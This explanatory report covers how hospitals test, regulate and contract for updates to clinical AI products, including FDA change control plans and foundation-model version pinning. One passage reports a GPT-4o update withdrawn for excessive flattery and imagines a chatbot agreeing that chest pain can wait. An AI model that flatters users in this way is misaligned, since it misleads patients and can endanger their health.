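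A reference set also loses value when developers learn from it. Suppose a vendor tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that scores highest on a 300-case reference set. If the prompts' errors are independent, the chosen prompt will typically score about 93% by luck. The cases may also end up in a model's training data, as may have happened with the published licensing questions in the GPT-4 study.

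Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases alone doesn't prevent this. They recommend using cases that played no part in choosing the new version, or limiting how much testers tell developers after each attempt. The Stop TB Partnership could keep its X-rays away from the vendors, but a hospital testing a note-writing product that runs on the vendor's computers has to send its cases there.

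### AI graders that change

Clinicians can't read thousands of notes for every update, so many teams have a language model grade them. The maker of that model may update it too. Abou Mrad and colleagues treat the updated model as a new grader even if its name stays the same.

In Yu and colleagues' study, models graded texts, so the results show how large the effect of changing models could be. A team that used the simple prompt and moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have seen many grades change even though the texts stayed the same.

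A lower score in a regression test can come from a change in the product or in the AI grader that scores its notes. To help tell these apart, the hospital keeps a batch of notes that clinicians have already graded and has the AI grader score them again before each test. If those scores change, the grader has changed, since the notes are the same. If they hold steady and the new version's notes score lower, the product is the more likely cause. Clinicians also have to grade some recent notes, because the old ones can't show whether the AI grader still works on current visits.

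A grader can be consistent and still inaccurate. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight grader designs were good at spotting added or altered facts but could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Detection of missing facts partly recovered when the grader checked every fact in the transcript against the note. In an evaluation of a pediatric product, AI graders that gave pass-or-fail verdicts passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians considered unsafe. Clinicians should therefore check the notes for the allergy cases themselves.

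The problem is worse if the vendor used the same grader to choose the update. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI grader and by 13.1 according to another. The prompt also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A vendor that relied only on the first grader's score would have considered the change a clear success.

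### Monitoring a shared capability

A hospital with dozens of language-model products may not have the staff to test each one. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring capabilities, such as summarizing or translating, across all the products that use the same model. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Reviewers find a few omissions in each, too few to be significant. The combined results show that the omissions occur when the input is very long, so the hospital shortens the inputs for all three products.

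Combining counts from several products makes a real change easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose reviewers read 200 documents a month from each of three products and normally find two omissions per product, but one month they find four per product. For any one product, four or more omissions would happen by chance about 14% of the time. For all three together, 12 or more omissions instead of the usual six would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

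Combining results can also hide a problem. If reviewers found eight omissions in the visit notes and two in each of the other products, the total would again be 12. The visit notes alone would give much stronger evidence of a problem than the total, because eight or more omissions would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. They would also show where the problem was.

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or of ways to measure them, and that there are too many measures to check by hand. AI graders could do much of the checking, but they would need monitoring too. Very high-risk uses would probably still need their own tests.

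In the studies of upgrades, GPT-5 Mini did worse than its predecessor with one prompt and better with another on the same task. An upgrade could therefore improve one product that summarizes text and worsen another that uses the same model. Monitoring a shared capability may catch a fault that affects every product, but it is a weak substitute for testing a high-risk product with its own prompts. This monitoring also requires the hospital to know which model each product uses, and vendors don't always disclose that.

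### What hospitals and buyers do

It is unclear how many hospitals test updates in any of these ways. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 publications up to November 2023 that describe how to monitor clinical AI. Only nine reported testing or using the method in clinical care, not counting shadow running. A third of the 39 were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline among them gave little advice on which measures or statistics to use. These numbers don't include hospitals that test updates without publishing the results.

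Moscow's health department is one of the few buyers documented to have tested successive versions of a product. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes its tests of Celsus, which looks for breast cancer. Testers ran five versions on a set of 100 examinations, half of them with suspicious findings. To pass, a version needed an AUROC of at least 0.81, and no measure could be more than 10% below the vendor's claim.

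| Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

The first version failed, and the vendor revised it over the next month. The second version passed with exactly the minimum AUROC. The city then ran the product on about 593,000 examinations from 112 clinics. After two years and nine months of testing, the city's compulsory health insurance began to pay for the product's use. Two of the researchers worked for the vendor.

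The updates improved the product overall, but not on every measure. Specificity fell by eight percentage points in version 0.17.0, and sensitivity fell by seven in version 0.18.0. Both versions passed because the rules had testers compare each one with the vendor's claims, not with the previous version. With about 50 examinations in each group, these changes amount to three or four cases and could be due to chance. The testers also chose a new threshold for each version using the same 100 examinations, which makes the results look better than they should and may explain why sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions.

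The vendor received a report after each test, and the 100 examinations are now public. Future versions could therefore do well on them without being better for new patients.

The program didn't repeat the accuracy test after code fixes that left the model's design unchanged, and relied on routine monitoring to catch any harm. The 2025 faults in Anthropic's systems show the risk of skipping the test, since they came from the software around the model.

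As part of that monitoring, an expert radiologist scored a random sample of the product's results, at first 20 examinations a month and later 80. The score dropped in months 15 and 16. The researchers attribute this to a change of radiologist in month 15, but version 0.17.0 also went into use that month, so we can't tell from the scores which change caused the drop.

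## The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Moscow's health department could set conditions for new versions because it decided which products its clinics used. In the US, the FDA provides the main outside check on a vendor's updates, but this check covers only products that count as medical devices.

A vendor must generally make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device's intended use or making any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most AI devices follow the 510(k) route, in which the vendor shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The vendor makes the first judgment about whether a change is significant. If it decides that a change to a 510(k) device is not significant, it documents the change internally and can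 release it without asking the FDA, so a silent update can be legal.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a vendor submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. If the FDA authorizes both, the vendor can later make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA had let vendors submit such plans for some time before the law, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

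The FDA's current advice on writing a plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced December 2024 guidance of the same title. The only reported difference, mentioned in a single line of *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), is that the FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), had endorsed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk, describes the same three-part plan in the August version, so the technical advice appears to be unchanged.

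### The three parts of a plan

The first part is the description of modifications, a short list of specific changes that the vendor can test. The FDA considers three kinds suitable:

- better measured performance, for example after retraining on new data of the same type
- new sources of input, such as another model of scanner or a new version of its software
- use in a particular group of patients, after retraining on more data from that group

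The vendor also states how often it expects to update the product, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version. A plan can allow versions to differ between hospitals, as versions of Epic's locally tuned sepsis model do.

The FDA illustrates the limits of these plans with examples. A vendor of patient-monitoring software could use a plan to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms, but would need a new submission to add a new kind of prediction. A vendor of a skin-lesion tool could use a plan to extend the tool to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not to offer it directly to patients.

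The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the vendor will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and it sets the acceptance limits in advance. The FDA recommends keeping the test cases away from developers and generally taking them from hospitals that supplied no training data. The vendor should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one.

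The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a plan allows both a lower threshold and a new scanner. If the new scanner's images raise the scores, as the upgraded mammography machines in Scotland did, a lower threshold that worked well on the old scanner could flag far too many patients.

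The guidance is only advice, but an authorized plan has legal force. If a vendor departs from its plan, the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order against the vendor. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

### Retraining a breast cancer detector

Suppose a vendor's plan allows it to retrain a breast cancer detector once a year. The protocol specifies a test set of 2,000 mammography examinations, 400 of them from women with cancer, from clinics that supplied no training data. It also sets three limits. The first retraining gives these invented results:

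| Measure | Original version | Retrained version | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 400 cancers | 352 (88.0%) | 360 (90.0%) | Rule out a loss of 3 points | Pass |
| Specificity, 1,600 healthy women | 1,440 (90.0%) | 1,456 (91.0%) | Rule out a loss of 2 points | Pass |
| Sensitivity, 80 cancers imaged on one make of machine | 70 (87.5%) | 64 (80.0%) | Observed loss of 5 points at most | Fail |

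The first two limits are non-inferiority tests. They ask whether the data rule out a loss larger than a set margin, so a small test set makes them harder to pass. The retrained version found 20 cancers that the original had missed and missed 12 that the original had found. The difference in sensitivity is (20 − 12) ÷ 400, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(20 + 12 − 8² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 1.4 percentage points

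The 95% interval therefore runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 4.8. A loss of 3 points is outside it, so the version passes. For specificity, with 56 gains and 40 losses, the largest plausible loss is 0.2 points.

The retrained version fails the third limit because eight of the 12 newly missed cancers were in images from one make of machine, where it found only two that the old version had missed. Under the guidance, the vendor must record the failure and can't release the version. The one exception is that if the vendor finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a clinic that labeled its images wrongly, it can correct the problem and test again. It can't relax the 5-point limit, because that would change the plan.

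It is uncertain whether this failure protected anyone. A split of eight losses to two gains has a p-value of 0.11, so the drop could be due to chance, and the vendor may have held back a better product. But a looser limit would let through more versions that really are worse for some women. The vendor proposes the numbers, and the FDA reviews them with the rest of the submission.

At the first retraining, the original version is also the most recent one, but in later years comparing with each guards against a different problem. Several small losses could add up to a large one if the vendor compared each version only with the one before, while comparing only with the original could let an update pass even if it undid an earlier improvement, as Moscow's rules did.

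Even together, the two comparisons would not limit the number of negative flips unless the vendor chose to add a limit. If the 12 newly missed cancers had been spread evenly across the machines, this version would have passed.

At least one vendor has described a real update to a product whose FDA authorization included a change control plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on a locked set of cases, with no patient in both the training and test data. Before release, they also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients to confirm that its performance was not worse by more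 than a set margin.

### What hospitals learn about an update

The FDA recommends that the labeling, which includes the instructions for use, state that the product has a predetermined change control plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the data supporting it and the product's current performance. It should explain how users will hear about changes, for example through a version history. If versions differ between hospitals, the labeling should reflect that.

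This would help a clinic whose threshold no longer suits a new version, as could happen with CAD4TB. The FDA wants users to be told about an update partly so that they interpret the new output correctly. But a summary of current performance would not reveal negative flips. A hospital would need either the results for each case or its own regression test to find them.

A new version of a device also generally needs a new unique device identifier (UDI). A hospital could record the UDI and check it for changes, but it would miss some updates, because federal rules let the vendor decide how much devices can differ and still count as the same version.

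The vendor proposes how and when to notify users, and it can leave trade secrets out of both the labeling and the public summary of the device. The FDA's guidance on these plans applies only to devices that have one, and it does not cover changes too small to need a submission.

### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

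The available information on the 43 plans included a list of changes for 90%, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. So for about one plan in four, a hospital could not find out in advance how it would hear about an update. Among the plans that described notification, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% used messages in the product, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Almost half used only one method, and staff could easily miss an update announced only in a revised instruction manual.

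*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher count. It found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone (16.7%), including 15 radiology devices. The radiology figure is hard to reconcile with *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review that found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for all other years, including 2024.

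The FDA's records may be part of the problem. For nine of the 34 devices, the review found that the FDA's public database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancies by hand. A hospital that wants to know whether its product has a plan should probably ask the vendor.

The review also scored the public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. The average score was 5, and at least one device scored 0. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the product's performance or the amount of drift that would lead the vendor to retrain it. Vendors may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but hospitals can't check them.

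### Plans for rented foundation models

A plan assumes that the vendor decides when the product changes. A vendor that rents a foundation model makes only some of those decisions.

If the vendor uses a dated snapshot of a supplier's model, it could plan a switch to a later one. It would run the new snapshot through its clinical tests and keep the old one if the new one failed. The vendor can commit to this protocol even though the supplier makes the change, because the vendor still chooses whether to adopt it. But the vendor has to describe the change specifically, and "whatever model our supplier releases next" is not specific. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement." The vendor also can't easily show that its test cases were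 absent from the new model's training data, since it usually doesn't know what those data were.

The supplier may eventually switch off the old snapshot. If the new one has failed its tests by then, the vendor would have to find another model, which would probably require a new submission, or withdraw the product.

If the vendor instead uses a model name that always points to the newest version, the supplier can change the product at any time. The vendor could test the new model only after patients had been exposed to it, so it couldn't keep the promise to hold back a version that fails testing. Such a product probably couldn't follow a predetermined change control plan.

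A protocol for planned changes would not catch unplanned faults like those in Anthropic's systems in 2025, so a vendor would also need to monitor the API endpoint.

The simplest solution is for the vendor to run an open model on computers it controls. The vendor would then decide on every change to the weights and the serving software, much as it would with a model it trained itself.

In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, so there was little practice to learn from. In March 2026, the FDA had given a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's generative AI product for patients. This status brings closer contact with the FDA during development and faster review, but does not allow the company to sell the product.

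The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in 2026. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include foundation model companies and device vendors, supports this approach in principle in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Neither measure would reveal a silent update, since a product could make twice as many errors without acting more independently or making more serious ones.

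The FDA may soon issue more guidance on AI, which is among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### Products outside the device rules

Section 520(o) of the same Act excludes some software from the definition of a device, including certain tools for administration, record keeping and decision support. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support emphasizes that clinicians should be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on it.

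Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for the decision-support exclusion, so products that detect signs of cancer or tuberculosis in images are devices. The FDA has refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, according to the review of radiology plans.

Many note-writing products fall outside the device rules because they document care without diagnosing or treating anyone. The vendor of such a product can change its foundation model without a submission or a change control plan, and the FDA's labeling advice doesn't apply. The FDA's rules therefore miss a large source of silent updates, even though a mistake in a note, such as a missing allergy, can affect treatment.

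An update can also turn a product into a medical device. For example, a tool that only summarized visits could become one if its vendor added a feature that suggests diagnoses nobody mentioned. The vendor would be the first to judge whether the update had made the tool a device.

### Faster updates and missing evidence

The main argument for plans is speed. If every significant improvement needs a new submission, patients wait longer for improvements, and vendors may decide that small ones aren't worth the effort. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns of regulatory bottlenecks without well-designed plans. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices.

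Speed can also matter for safety, because a hospital using the AI on patients would need a correction quickly after a machine upgrade like the one in Scotland. A plan that covered new machine software would let the vendor test and release the correction without a new submission, but it would not require the machine's manufacturer to warn the AI vendor before the upgrade.

Under a plan, the vendor must also commit to limits before it sees the results. This is an advantage over an ordinary update, where a vendor can see a disappointing result and then decide it doesn't matter.

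The main objection to these plans is that the vendor runs the tests and keeps the results in its own records. If the vendor later makes a new submission, it should summarize its updates, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. An FDA inspector could ask for the records sooner, but a hospital cannot demand them unless its contract gives it that right.

Congress included one safeguard against a chain of unreviewed versions. When another company claims that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan.

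The evidence for the original device may also be limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Testing under a plan can show that a new version is about as accurate as the old one on a test set. But for nearly all these devices, it can't show that the new version helps patients as much, because nobody measured the old version's effect on patient outcomes.

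On balance, a device with a change control plan is a better choice for a hospital than one whose vendor makes the same changes without limits set in advance. But a vendor without a plan must still submit significant changes to the FDA, which reviews each one individually. With a plan, the FDA reviews the changes in advance instead, which is reasonable for retraining on similar data but much riskier for replacing the whole model.

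### Planned changes in the EU and UK

Under the European Union's medical device law, a significant change can require a new conformity assessment, the EU's counterpart to an FDA review. The cost and paperwork often lead vendors to keep their AI fixed once it is on the market, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. That protects hospitals from some silent updates but leaves them with models that can't adapt as patients and equipment change. The proposed reform would introduce plans like the FDA's, but they would cover only changes that a vendor can foresee when it applies, and vendors of the most innovative products often can't foresee them.

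The EU's AI Act already contains a similar exception. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this documentation must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the device law. A vendor may therefore have to judge the same update twice by different standards.

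*Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends controls that would help with silent updates: traceable versions, criteria for when an update needs new tests, staged releases, and preset rules for stopping or reversing an update.

In 2023, the UK's MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for such plans. Under these principles, changes should be clearly defined and the vendor should be able to verify them. The principles are guidance and, unlike section 515C, create no legal exemption. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, finalized a document on how its members could adopt plans, so regulators elsewhere may follow a similar model. In its 2025 draft, the forum gave much the same reason as the FDA, that slow reviews can delay useful software updates (IMDRF, 2025).

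### Monitoring devices already in use

None of these plans removes the need to check products in hospitals. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's adverse event database is poorly suited to this because nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy. Negative flips are also hard to report because clinicians rarely know when they happen.

In 2025, the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the products (Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*). The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The American Medical Informatics Association called for continuous drift monitoring and for hospitals to share data (AMIA's *Washington Download*, 2025).

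Hospitals that pooled their results by version might see a rise in rare errors that no single hospital could distinguish from chance.

The FDA has since hired ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. News of the work first appeared on November 18, 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices after installation, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The project is too new to have produced results. It can link a decline in performance to an update only if the hospitals record which version they were using and when it changed.

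ECRI also runs a network where hospitals can report problems. In August 2026, it expanded the network and called for more data on AI errors in patient care. Such reports can reveal a fault that staff at several hospitals notice, like notes that suddenly contain the wrong drug. They are less likely to reveal a missing alert, and no one can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many times the AI was used.

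ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, when they buy an AI product, how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take the product offline.

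## Pinned versions, vendor notice and responsibility

A hospital that has just tested a product usually wants the vendor to leave it unchanged. A vendor that owns its model can agree to that, and more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2025. A vendor that uses another company's foundation model can pin a version, but only for as long as that company keeps it available.

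### Dated names and moving names

OpenAI's name gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one snapshot, so a vendor that uses this name in its requests has pinned that snapshot. The undated name gpt-5-mini is an alias that OpenAI can point to a different snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked what would happen to this alias once the dated snapshot was shut down, and whether switching to the alias was safe.

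Moving to a new model through an alias would be risky for a clinical vendor, because the alias still returns notes that look normal and staff might not notice the change. A request for a retired snapshot instead returns an error, which staff would notice quickly.

OpenAI classifies each model as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced end date. A deprecated model has an end date but still works, and a shut-down model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation.

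Vendors can also shut down model names that point to the newest version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave notice on May 8, 2026, that it would shut down gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. It shut down both on August 10.

Many vendors buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own retirement schedule and terminology. On Azure, a deprecated model is closed to new customers, and some models are retired without being deprecated first, according to a copy of Microsoft's page on *model retirements*. If a vendor's product runs in each hospital's own Azure account, a new hospital might not be able to get the version that existing customers use.

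Azure can also upgrade a model automatically. In 2025, a customer could choose one of three settings:

- upgrade when Microsoft makes a newer version the default
- upgrade when the current version retires
- never upgrade, in which case the product stops working at retirement

The second setting automatically switches the vendor to a different model on the retirement date, even if the vendor believes it has pinned a version. The third setting is safer for clinical use, provided the vendor changes models before that date.

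### One snapshot from release to shutdown

The life of gpt-5-2025-08-07 shows how long a pin can last.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases the snapshot |
| June 11, 2026 | OpenAI tells customers it will close the snapshot |
| December 11, 2026 | OpenAI's own API is due to stop serving it |
| February 5, 2027 | Azure is due to retire it |

OpenAI's notice and shutdown dates come from Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, which lists five other snapshots shutting down on the same day. The Azure date comes from an AI-generated answer on Microsoft's support site, which refers customers to the official retirement page for the authoritative date. The same answer gives April 15, 2026, as the retirement date of gpt-5-chat, whose version number is also 2025-08-07. A contract that named only "GPT-5, version 2025-08-07" could therefore refer to either model,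 and the two retire almost ten months apart.

The snapshot will have lasted 16 months on OpenAI's API, but a hospital would get less use from it. Suppose a vendor spent three months building and testing its product on the snapshot, and a hospital then spent two months on its own tests. The hospital would start using the product in January 2026. OpenAI would announce the shutdown five months later, and the hospital's test results would apply for 11 months in all.

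OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement. The vendor would have to run its clinical cases through a different model, and its hospitals would have to decide whether to repeat their own tests.

### What a pin protects

Medical trial reports state the drug's formulation and dose, or the device's version, so that readers know what the results apply to. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of consumer chatbots often can't specify the version they tested. A hospital that pins its AI system to a fixed version can report which version it tested.

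Pinning a version also makes errors easier to trace. If a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, the hospital can run the recording through the same version several times and see whether the omission recurs. If errors become more common while the version stays the same, the hospital can look first at other causes, such as a new microphone or a different mix of patients.

However, pinning a model version does not prevent every change in its behavior. A model's maker can change safety policies and serving systems behind an unchanged API endpoint, as Chishti and colleagues explain. Anthropic's 2025 faults came from its serving systems, and hourly tests found changes even at endpoints with dated names. A stricter safety filter could make a note-writing product refuse to record a patient's account of drug use, even if the model's weights had not changed.

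Pinning the foundation model also leaves the vendor free to change its own prompts. Those changes may matter less on average than a change of model, since newer foundation models moved Hyperscribe's median score far more than Canvas Medical's own changes did. If other products behave similarly, pinning prevents the changes with the largest effect, but the vendor still has to test the others.

### What an old version costs

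Staying with an old version also means keeping its errors. With the Norwegian mammography update, 81 cancers gained the top score and 35 lost it. A screening program that refused the update to avoid those 35 losses would also have missed the 81 gains.

Most of the updates documented in sepsis prediction, tuberculosis screening and mammography were improvements on average. Updates can also fix faults quickly. Gorijavolu and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained of excessive flattery. Such a fault could be dangerous if a patient asked a chatbot whether chest pain can wait and it agreed when it should have disagreed, so nobody would want a product pinned to that version.

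Vendors can't avoid updates forever, because model providers retire old models. In an email that a forum user posted as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was closing a set of older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". New models also come out quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*. A vendor that updates only when a model is shut down makes fewer but larger changes, so it is harder to tell which part of a change caused a new error.

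These are good reasons to adopt better versions, but they don't justify adopting them unannounced. Delaying an update for testing does fairly little harm. The Norwegian update gave the top score to a net 46 more cancers among 117,709 examinations. A program that screens 100 women each weekday would screen about 4,300 women during a two-month delay, so about two fewer cancers would get the top score. During those two months, the program could check whether its old threshold still worked.

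If a version is dangerous, a hospital may reasonably let the vendor withdraw or urgently repair it without advance notice and explain the change the same day.

### Notice, overlap and a way back

A compromise is to accept updates only with advance notice, a period when both versions are available, and a way to return to the old one. OpenAI already gives vendors much of this for dated snapshots. From June to December 2026, a vendor could send the same cases to GPT-5 and its replacement, or run the replacement in shadow mode.

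The length of notice depends on the kind of model. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists OpenAI's minimum notice as three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for preview models. Safety or legal problems can shorten these periods. OpenAI advises against using preview models for critical work unless the customer can switch at short notice, and a hospital that plans a two-week shadow test can't.

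The notices can change. According to a correction in the posted email, one model is not closing after all. In June 2026, OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement for an older image model due to close on December 1. It later switched its recommendation to two versions of GPT-Image-2.6, released on November 4. A customer that had tested gpt-image-2 over the summer could still use it, but would have had less than a month to test the newer versions before the shutdown.

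A vendor can't return to the old snapshot after it shuts down, so a vendor that switches late has little time to discover a mistake. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 notes a year, and a new version leaves an important fact out of one note in 500. Clinicians check one note in 20 against their own brief version. If the vendor switched on December 1, clinicians would have a 24% chance of checking at least one faulty note before the old snapshot shut down on December 11. If the vendor switched on September 12, they would have 90 days and a 92% chance. One omission wouldn't prove that the update was at fault, but it would give the hospital a reason to test the old version again while it was still available.

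The larger weakness is that these terms protect the vendor rather than the hospital. OpenAI notifies its customers, but a hospital that buys a finished product is the vendor's customer. The vendor may have six months' notice, two versions to compare and the option to return to the old one, and still switch every hospital to the new version overnight.

Some software companies do pass the notice on. Make, which sells workflow automation software, told customers in its notice *OpenAI* that workflows using the two "latest" models would stop running on August 10, 2026. Customers could no longer select those models for new steps, and Make listed replacements for existing steps. Customers had to switch models themselves, but they knew the deadline and could choose when to do it. A hospital could ask its note-writing vendor for the same information, along with the vendor's test results.

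### What hospitals can find out

DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes review committees and validation studies as nearly universal before hospitals start using a product, but it is much less clear who checks the same product 18 months later. AI features that a vendor switches on inside existing business software may never go before a committee.

Even a hospital that wants to check may have no version number to record, as Fox and colleagues found with note-writing products. Gorijavolu and colleagues had the same problem with consumer chatbots in 2026. They built simulated users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances, and planned to measure whether the chatbots' health advice varied between them. The models changed without traceable version identifiers, so another team couldn't reliably repeat the work. The chat websites also didn't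 disclose which user information affected the answers, and the researchers couldn't always reset a session to a clean starting point. Terms of use and bot detection restricted large-scale testing.

The paper calls on companies to provide stable version identifiers and to publish changelogs whenever a change to the model, its safety features or its personalization affects health advice. It also asks them to disclose what kinds of user information can influence an answer, and to let independent researchers test the products without risking their accounts or a lawsuit. The paper describes these barriers but does not measure how often a chatbot's advice got worse, so it supports the case for better records more than any claim of harm.

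A changelog of this kind would also help hospitals, but if they can have only one, a version identifier is more useful. A changelog depends on the company's judgment about which changes affect health advice. An identifier on every output lets a hospital see when something changed and rerun its reference set, even if the company considered the change unimportant.

HTI-1, a US federal rule published in 2024, required makers of certified electronic record systems to tell users about the predictive tools they supplied, starting in 2025. They had to disclose how they monitored each tool's validity and how often they updated it. The rule didn't require a warning before each update, and it didn't cover tools that a hospital bought separately from another company. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements as part of a broader deregulation of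 health software.

In an interview with TechNation, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called on the federal office that runs certification to update its requirements for AI connected to health records. The association says physicians need clear information on a product's effectiveness, validity, safety and limitations. Physicians would need that information again after each major update, since it may have changed.

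### Writing the terms into a contract

Federal disclosure rules are limited and may shrink, so a hospital's contract is the more dependable place for these terms. Chishti and colleagues use "production contract" to mean a written list of the limits an update has to meet in regression tests. It is a technical document, not a legal one, but a hospital could attach its own limits to the purchase agreement so that both sides know in advance what counts as a failed update.

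The table suggests terms that would address the problems in the documented cases. The periods are illustrative.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Version record | Mark each output with the product version, the exact foundation model and the service that hosts it |
| Notice | Give 60 days' warning of a change to the model, prompts, filters or threshold |
| Urgent repairs | Explain the repair on the day it happens |
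| Overlap | Let the hospital run both versions for 30 days before the switch |
| Way back | Keep the old version available for 90 days after the switch |
| Supplier faults | Pass on the dates and likely effects of any fault at the model's maker or host |

The vendor could have met these periods for gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI announced on June 11 that it would shut the model down on December 11. To keep the old version available for 90 days before the shutdown, the vendor would have had to switch by September 12, and therefore notify its hospitals by July 14. That would have left 33 days after the announcement to choose a replacement and complete its first tests.

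These terms would not have worked for gpt-5.3-chat-latest, because they require at least 150 days and OpenAI shut the model down 94 days after giving notice. A vendor that accepted them would have to avoid such models or start looking for a replacement before the shutdown was announced. A small vendor might also charge more to cover the cost of running two versions for months. For a low-risk product, such as one that drafts appointment reminders, a hospital could reasonably settle for a version record and a few days' notice.

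A vendor can more realistically promise to monitor its endpoint and report what it finds than to keep the model "unchanged", since it can't control its supplier's servers.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Suppose a vendor moves its note-writing product to a new foundation model without telling anyone. A month later, a note omits a patient's penicillin allergy, the doctor signs it, and another doctor prescribes penicillin.

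On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for harm from clinical AI among developers, the organizations that use their products, and physicians. As Vaidya (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, much of how a product is built and installed is beyond physicians' control, so no one should rely on them to protect patients from faulty products.

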